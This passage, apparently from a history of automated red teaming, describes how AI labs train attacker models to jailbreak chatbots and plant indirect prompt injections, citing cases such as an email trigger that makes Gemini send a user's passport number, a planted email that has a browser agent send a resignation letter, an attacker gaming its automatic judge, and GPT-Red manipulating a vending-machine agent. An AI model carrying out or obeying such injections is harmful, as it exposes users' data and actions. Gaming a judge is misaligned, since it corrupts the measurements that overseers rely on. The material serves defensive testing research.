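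They generate the goals by showing a language model a few examples and asking for 200 more, and by having a model convert existing human attacks into goals. Each goal comes with a criterion for success. For example, if the goal is to make a chatbot urge its user to exercise daily, the criterion is that the reply does so. During training, they ask a language model whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and the probability of "yes" becomes the attacker's reward. The team calls this a rule-based reward.

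A separate reward for each goal makes it possible to test for failures that no general classifier could recognise. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, someone hides an instruction in a web page that a user asks a chatbot to summarise. If the chatbot follows the instruction and advises the user to exercise, the advice is harmless in itself, but the reply is a failure because the user asked for a summary.

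The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal in succession and is told to try something different each time. Its full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The second factor rewards the first attack in a series for resembling an example written for that goal, and the third rewards later attacks for differing from earlier ones. The last factor discourages padding, which would otherwise be an easy way to make an attack look different. Because the factors are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets only 0.09 from these two factors, whereas their average would be 0.5.

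The diversity factor compares the attacks' embeddings. An ordinary comparison would treat two attacks on different subjects as different even if both used the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article. The team therefore removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. If $\phi(p)$ is the embedding of attack $p$, and the matrix $P$ picks out the part that can be explained by the goals, then

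$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P, \qquad R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big).$$

The reward for attack number $T$ thus depends on the earlier attack whose style is most similar to its own.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training. For prompt injections, the team used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. They trained the attackers to hide instructions in web pages, then tested them on hiding instructions in the results that software tools return to the chatbot. For jailbreaks, they took 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals from Anthropic's collection of human-written attacks. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply.

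The table gives averages over ten attacks per goal, and over three training runs for the trained attackers. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Injections: success | Injections: diversity | Jailbreaks: success | Jailbreaks: diversity | Jailbreaks: diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 2% | 0.23 | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning as in 2022 | – | – | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
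| Curiosity rewards | – | – | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal rewards, single attacks | 32% | 0.21 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goal rewards, series of attacks | 42% | 0.20 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goal rewards, series, style reward | 35% | 0.20 | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

For indirect prompt injections, the new rewards raised the success rate from almost zero to between 32% and 42%, with little loss of variety. The two older kinds of trained attacker are missing from this test because both need a general classifier as the judge. Beutel and colleagues believe theirs was the first published method for automating red teaming with such injections.

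The 2022 trade-off between success and variety was most extreme in the jailbreak results. The attacker representing the DeepMind method, a simplified copy without the supervised stage that preceded reinforcement learning in 2022, succeeded 96% of the time but with almost no variety. The new attackers succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. The success rate of the curiosity attacker, based on the method of Hong and colleagues, differed so much between runs (69%, give or take 42 points) that its average means little.

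But the attackers in the jailbreak test largely ignored their assigned goals. Their reward averaged two scores, one for meeting the goal's criterion and one from the moderation classifier, and they learned to satisfy the classifier. Judged by the criteria alone, the single-attack version succeeded 15% of the time, and the two versions that wrote series of attacks succeeded only 3% of the time. Further experiments by the team suggest that the variety came more from keeping attacks close to the varied examples than from the goal rewards. The central idea worked for injections, where the criterion was the only measure of success, but mostly failed for jailbreaks.

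The newer method greatly helps developers who want varied examples to train on, but it adds nothing for testers who only want to know whether a model can be broken. When only the best of the ten attacks on each goal counts, both the 2022-style attacker and the attackers that wrote series of attacks succeeded every time.

Beutel and colleagues write that they "build on work from Perez et al." in training the attacker. They also cite the paper's finding that few-shot prompting produces varied but mostly unsuccessful attacks, and they built on this finding to generate goals. For rule-based rewards, they credit Sparrow, OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues, and they use Sparrow's rule against stereotypes as their example. OpenAI's method therefore draws on two DeepMind papers, Perez et al. for the attacker and Sparrow for part of the judge.

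### Where the nine authors went

People who change jobs take their knowledge with them, so a method can also spread without a citation. The table shows what each of the nine authors did for the 2022 paper and then for Sparrow, according to the two papers' lists of authors, contributions and acknowledgements.

| Author | 2022 paper | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | Led the research and experiments | – |
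| Saffron Huang | Analysed dialogues and variety, training code | – |
| Francis Song | Training code | Thanked for work on algorithms |
| Trevor Cai | Training code | – |
| Roman Ring | Training code | Thanked for work on algorithms |
| John Aslanides | Training code | Infrastructure and training |
| Amelia Glaese | Training code | Joint lead |
| Nat McAleese | Training code, helped run experiments | Joint lead and supervisor |
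| Geoffrey Irving | Supervised | Supervised |

Six of the red teaming paper's nine authors had some part in Sparrow, which explains how Sparrow came to use the list prompt and the reinforcement learning set-up. Because they already knew the method, Sparrow is weak evidence that the published paper persuaded anyone to use it.

Several authors later left DeepMind. Perez was publishing with Anthropic by August 2022, when its study of human red teaming appeared. Cai co-authored OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023. McAleese was at OpenAI by June 2024, when he led a study of models that point out bugs in code written by other models. Irving became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about AI, and by 2025 was also publishing with Anthropic.

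Glaese's move to OpenAI is the most suggestive. In December 2024, the month of OpenAI's red-teaming paper, she co-authored the company's paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about safety rules. Alex Beutel and Johannes Heidecke were co-authors of both papers. They could have discussed the attacker and the rule-based rewards with Glaese, who had worked on the originals.

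They may not have learned of either idea from her, since both were in print and GPT-4's developers had already used rule-based rewards. Beutel had also worked on model-written tests himself, co-writing a 2022 paper on generating text to check models for unfairness. Radharapu and colleagues list that paper among the works AART builds on.

Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic also commented on each other's drafts. Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's human red-teaming study, commented on a draft of the Sparrow paper. Maja Trebacz, one of four authors listed as equal contributors to the Sparrow paper, commented on a draft of *Constitutional AI*. Ideas could therefore have passed in either direction without being cited.

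Christophe Dupuy helped develop Amazon's FLIRT, a feedback loop that grew out of DeepMind's few-shot generator. He later co-wrote *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), which automates attacks in conversations and in several languages. They found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than with single questions in English. Dupuy's experience with FLIRT probably informed this work, but a shared author does not show which parts, if any, came from DeepMind's generator.

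### What a hire can prove

Anthropic employed someone who knew the 2022 method thoroughly and had a model write more than 600,000 attack prompts, but this is weak evidence that it adopted the method. It could have done the same without him, since few-shot prompting was common knowledge and the company already had tens of thousands of human attacks to use as examples. Stronger evidence would be the use of one of the method's more specific features, such as favouring examples that a judge had scored highly, or a statement from Kundu or Perez about where the idea came from.

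The papers from Google, Meta and OpenAI all credit the 2022 paper and run a version of one of its generators, though none of the nine DeepMind authors worked on them. These companies were evidently able to adopt the method from the publication alone. Authors changing jobs matters more for spreading knowledge that papers tend to leave out, such as which prompts failed and how to keep reinforcement learning stable.

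### Credit to DeepMind or to the authors

The 2022 paper, which Perez led, lists him at both DeepMind and New York University, where he was a doctoral student, and gives his university email address. It lists the other eight authors only at DeepMind. Perez thanks the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for fellowships.

Perez brought some of the thinking behind the method with him to DeepMind. In 2019, he had led a study with researchers outside DeepMind in which one model learned to pick the passages that would persuade another model to give a particular answer. This closely resembles training an attacker to draw out a particular kind of reply. But in the 2022 paper's acknowledgements, the team also thanks Angeliki Lazaridou, a DeepMind researcher, for encouraging them to explore question generation, and seven of Perez's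 DeepMind co-authors wrote the reinforcement learning code.

DeepMind deserves the most credit for the parts of the work that needed its resources. Hardly anyone else could have trained a 280-billion-parameter attacker or checked a chatbot's replies against its training data. The prompted generators needed far fewer resources, as the appendix with the small attacker showed, and Perez could probably have developed them at a university with access to GPT-3. It seems fair to credit DeepMind and its team together for the comparison of four generators, and to give Perez more personal credit for the basic idea.

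Credit for later work depends on how the method reached it. DeepMind gets the credit for Sparrow, because the company kept the code and most of the people. Credit for AART, MART and OpenAI's attacker goes to the published paper. Perez himself gets most of the credit for Anthropic's model-written evaluations, because he would have known how to have one model write tests for another even if DeepMind had never published the paper.

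## What developers report testing before release

By late 2026, several AI companies were using attacker models to test their products before release, and often to train them as well. The main evidence is in system cards and in longer accounts of particular tests. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it and what they found. These documents are good evidence that developers use automated red teaming, but developers seldom name the research behind it in them.

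### From human testers to attacker models

OpenAI describes its earliest red teaming as mostly manual, including outside experts' tests of the image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. DeepMind and Anthropic also relied on human testers that year. By 2024, OpenAI used manual, automated and mixed methods.

Developers report much greater use of attacker models in their newest documents. These models wrote the prompts for the fixed set of jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on outside red teamers, a live bug bounty (which pays outsiders for finding faults), attackers that adapt to the model, and an automated audit of its behaviour.

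The failures that developers look for have also changed. Perez and colleagues tested what a chatbot would write. Google's and OpenAI's newer tests largely focus on indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in emails and web pages. The judge in these tests has to check what an agent does after reading them.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such tests. The Google DeepMind team found its first successful injections by hand. But testers could not keep up by hand because results varied from run to run and new versions of Gemini arrived quickly.

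In a typical test, the conversation already contains the user's passport number, and the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email contains the attacker's text, which the team calls the trigger. The attack succeeds if Gemini then issues a function call, the command by which it operates a tool, that emails the number to the attacker. The search looks for the trigger $x$ that maximises

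$$\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big].$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the private data and $M(u,d,x)$ is Gemini's output. The judge $A$ is a simple check that returns 1 if the output contains the right function call with the private data, and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't know $d$ in advance, so a good trigger has to work in many conversations. The team estimated the average from 2,000 synthetic conversations per scenario, and kept those used for testing separate from those used for the search.

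They built four attacks:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes a trigger, Gemini returns the probability of the harmful function call, and another model suggests improvements.
- Beam search starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make the harmful call more probable.
- The third attack adapts TAP, the branching search that garak and PyRIT also include.
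- In linear generation, a model sees triggers that have already worked and adapts them to new situations.

The actor-critic attack has the same name as the algorithm that trained DeepMind's 2022 attacker, but it improves the trigger text without changing the attacking model. Linear generation is closer to the 2022 method, whose stochastic few-shot generator also put earlier successes into the attacker's prompt. However, Shi and colleagues don't mention choosing the examples by judge score. That would be stronger evidence that the idea came from DeepMind's 2022 paper.

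### Why a strict judge makes the search harder

The 2022 judge gave each reply a probability of being offensive, so the attacker could learn from near misses. Google's judge records only success or failure. Gemini often called the email function correctly but left a placeholder instead of the passport number, and the team could not tell whether the trigger behind such a result was worth improving.

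For TAP, they replaced the usual score from a language model with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired function call. For the actor-critic attack, they used the average log-probability of the tokens in the harmful call, minus the same average for a refusal. Averaging can make an unlikely call look likely. Suppose a call has 20 tokens, the first with a probability of 0.001 and the rest with 0.99 each. The average corresponds to about 0.70 per token, but the chance of producing the whole call is less than one in a thousand.

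The attacks still worked well on a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection. In each of 12 scenarios, at least one of the first three attacks found a trigger that succeeded in more than 70% of 500 test conversations. Finding a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

These rates are not comparable with those in the 2022 paper, because DeepMind averaged over many questions, whereas Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best trigger out of fewer than 20 per attack. They chose that trigger by its score on the test conversations, which may also have raised the rates by a few points. Measuring the best trigger makes sense because a real attacker would send that one to thousands of people.

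### Training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks

Google used the successful triggers to train Gemini 2.5. It took examples from the first three attacks and used linear generation to produce many thousands more. To get a safe answer to each one, the team added a warning to Gemini 2.0's prompt and kept the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the trigger. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these answers and also trained it with reinforcement learning. DeepMind had done something similar with Sparrow in 2022.

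The table shows how often, in per cent, the best trigger stole a passport number. The team ran new searches against Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
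| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Training lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 47 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between attacks. It almost eliminated the attack that uses random tokens, while TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, still worked nearly every time through the calendar.

The team also replayed 1,799 prompts with triggers they had found for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team writes that without the new searches, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. A developer who kept reusing one fixed pool of questions, such as DeepMind's 500,000 from 2022, would risk the same mistake.

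The same problem affected separate defences. One, spotlighting, marks retrieved text with special tokens and tells the model not to trust instructions in it. The actor-critic attack got past it 18% of the time with triggers made for an undefended model, and 82% of the time when the search could take the defence into account. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as the older triggers in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence.

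In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than training. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, so using it in place of training could have a drawback.

The results cover the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. The attacks needed only one extra function call, and the team used the same attack algorithms for training and testing. Gemini 2.5 may therefore be weaker against an unfamiliar kind of attack than the table suggests.

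### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

Google prompted its attacking models, whereas OpenAI trained one by reinforcement learning, so that it learned from its successes and failures. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained this model to attack the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

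Before finalizing an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. DeepMind's 2022 attacker learned from scores during training, but wrote each question without seeing how the target would respond to it.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack may succeed only after a long series of actions. In the company's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office message, the agent finds the email and instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI contrasts such attacks, which can take tens or hundreds of steps, with earlier work that mostly produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted function call. Google's published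 tests were of the second kind.

OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, an advantage no outsider has because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to users. In 2022, Perez and colleagues similarly encouraged developers to use their access to a model's internal workings to stay ahead of outside attackers.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the findings to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and can feed in techniques it sees real attackers using. This red teaming continues after launch. In December 2025, OpenAI had just sent users a retrained agent because of a new class of attacks the attacker had found.

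The account is convincing evidence that OpenAI uses a trained attacker on a live product. But it contains no success rates and does not explain how OpenAI decides that an attack has succeeded, so a reader can't tell how much safer the new agent was than the old one.

### GPT-Red and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave far more detail seven months later in its paper on GPT-Red, an attacker it trained by self-play. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. In most of its tests, a program pauses the defender partway through an ordinary task and lets GPT-Red change one thing, such as a search result or a file. The defender then continues the task. Programs and language models check whether the attack was legitimate and whether it worked.

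Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, while people succeeded in 13%. Part of this gap arose because GPT-Red could rehearse against the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without rehearsing, and much better when it could rehearse. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would miss, so they don't treat the result as a reason to stop using human testers.

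GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

A trained attacker model can still exploit the judge, as Perez and colleagues had warned. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the target's instructions banned certain Unicode symbols. The attacker prompted the target to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such borderline cases.

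By September 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to help test GPT-6 Astra before release. A fixed set of jailbreak tests used prompts that GPT-Red and other attackers had written to break earlier models. In a second set, attackers held conversations with Astra and adjusted to its answers. Astra passed a test in the second set only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, which is a stricter measure than HarmBench's average success rate.

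In OpenAI's own tests for indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth. The testing company Gray Swan ran a separate set of 1,810 attacks from its public contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The number of attempts explains part of the gap between Astra's two results, 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the attacks, since OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attackers like those in its own tests. Gray Swan's figure is therefore the better guide to how well Astra would resist a determined outsider.

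OpenAI took some precautions against this problem in its jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the attackers in the conversation tests were also new to Astra.

The tests closest in purpose to the 2022 paper are OpenAI's tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and the score is the share of its messages that follow OpenAI's policies. Like DeepMind's dialogue experiments, these tests are meant to find harm that develops over a conversation. OpenAI draws many of its other safety tests from difficult cases in its records of real conversations, a source the DeepMind team lacked.

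### How the newer loops differ from the 2022 one

The table compares DeepMind's loop with Google's and OpenAI's. The last column is about GPT-Red as OpenAI used it for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| | 2022 paper | Gemini 2.5 | ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the test cases | Gopher | Language models; beam search adds random tokens | A language model | A language model |
| Prompted or trained | Both | Prompted | Trained | Trained |
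| Feedback while writing an attack | None | Gemini's output or its probabilities | The agent's reasoning and actions | The target's actions, often with probabilities |
| Judge | Classifier or search for a format | Check for an exact function call | Not described | Programs and language models |
| Stage | Research on a finished chatbot | Development and training | Before and after launch | Training and tests before release |
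| Published results | 3.7% to 42.3% offensive replies | 0% to 94.6% for the best trigger | None | 0.21% of indirect injections succeed against Astra |
| Credit to the 2022 paper | – | None | None | Cited as earlier work |

All four loops have an attacker, a target and a test of success. The newer attackers differ most from DeepMind's in the feedback they get while writing attacks. They also start with a stated goal, such as stealing a password, so like PyRIT and TAP they are weak at finding unexpected failures. But Google's judge closely resembles the simple format search that the 2022 paper used to find Social Security numbers.

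### Anthropic's reliance on outside tests

Anthropic's cards give more prominence to measurements by other organisations. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, a model closely related to Claude Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injections. These results are brief but useful, because a developer can't tailor an outside test to its own training as easily as one it wrote itself.

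The automated audit in these cards is a different kind of test, and its results can be less favourable. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than an earlier Opus model. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, also uses an attacker, a target and a judge: one model probes another, and a third scores the conversation.

Anthropic also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic's policy associates with harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and the people it tried to influence were simulated. Any test that uses simulated people has this weakness, since they may be easier to fool than real ones.

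Independent researchers attacked two of Anthropic's models in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). They used four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful goals, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggest. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies exposed most of these weaknesses, while fixed tricks for disguising a request hardly worked any more. Google had found the same difference on Gemini, although it tested prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

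### Whether outsiders can assess the reports

Before most of these documents appeared, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) criticised the vagueness of such reports in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They compared red-teaming exercises in industry and surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who tested it and what decisions followed. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but warned that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions to guide future exercises.

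The Atlas account explains why OpenAI trained an attacker and how it uses the results, but it gives no success rate or number of attacks, so nobody outside the company can check the claim of progress. Google's paper is much easier to check because it sets out what the attacker can see and do, how many times each attack queried Gemini, and which attacks still succeed. However, Google also tested for other harms, such as unauthorised payments, and published only the results on data theft, which it calls representative.

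Changes to the tests also make comparisons over time difficult. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data keep changing. Replacing a test that has become too easy is reasonable, but readers then have to rely on the developer's own comparison of old and new models.

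The Astra card also contains improvements. It gives confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests and states that the main robustness tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to warn that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

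Outside testers have begun to publish their own accounts, which may help more than longer system cards. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Earlier models had refused such requests in the same situation. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version refused all such requests when the production safeguards were on.

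SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release and published a summary on 2 December, about two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out. The summary reports whether testing changed anything, which developers' documents often leave unclear.

The American standards agency NIST reports that its AI centre worked with Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute and several developers on a paper about a large public contest to attack AI agents. Because outsiders write the attacks, such a contest can expose faults that a developer's own attacker has learned to miss.

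### What the documents reveal about origins

Google's paper does not cite the 2022 paper, although it would be the most likely to do so because both come from DeepMind. Its reference list does include TAP, GCG, HarmBench and two later papers that Ethan Perez co-wrote. None of the 2022 paper's nine authors is among the 14 on Google's paper, and a member of the new team wrote the first version of the software. The evidence that Google's work descends directly from the 2022 method is therefore weak, although colleagues may have passed on ideas that nobody recorded.

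OpenAI's documents are easier to trace to the 2022 paper. The Astra card cites the GPT-Red paper, which cites both the 2022 paper and work by Beutel and colleagues that built on it. But Wallace and colleagues mention both works mainly to show how much broader GPT-Red's training is, so even this chain doesn't establish that GPT-Red's design came from DeepMind.

The Atlas attacker may well be an early relative of GPT-Red, though OpenAI has not said that they are related. Both were trained with reinforcement learning and could practise against the target, and OpenAI was already using GPT-Red's predecessors to train its models around the time of the Atlas account. The GPT-Red paper dates this use of the predecessors from GPT-5.2, while Wallace and colleagues give GPT-5.3 in their summary on OpenAI's website.

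Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on Google's tests of Gemini before they co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, which cites those tests. Both projects plant an instruction in something that an agent reads and then check what the agent does. Their experience with Gemini was therefore probably more useful for GPT-Red than the 2022 method, which provokes offensive replies.
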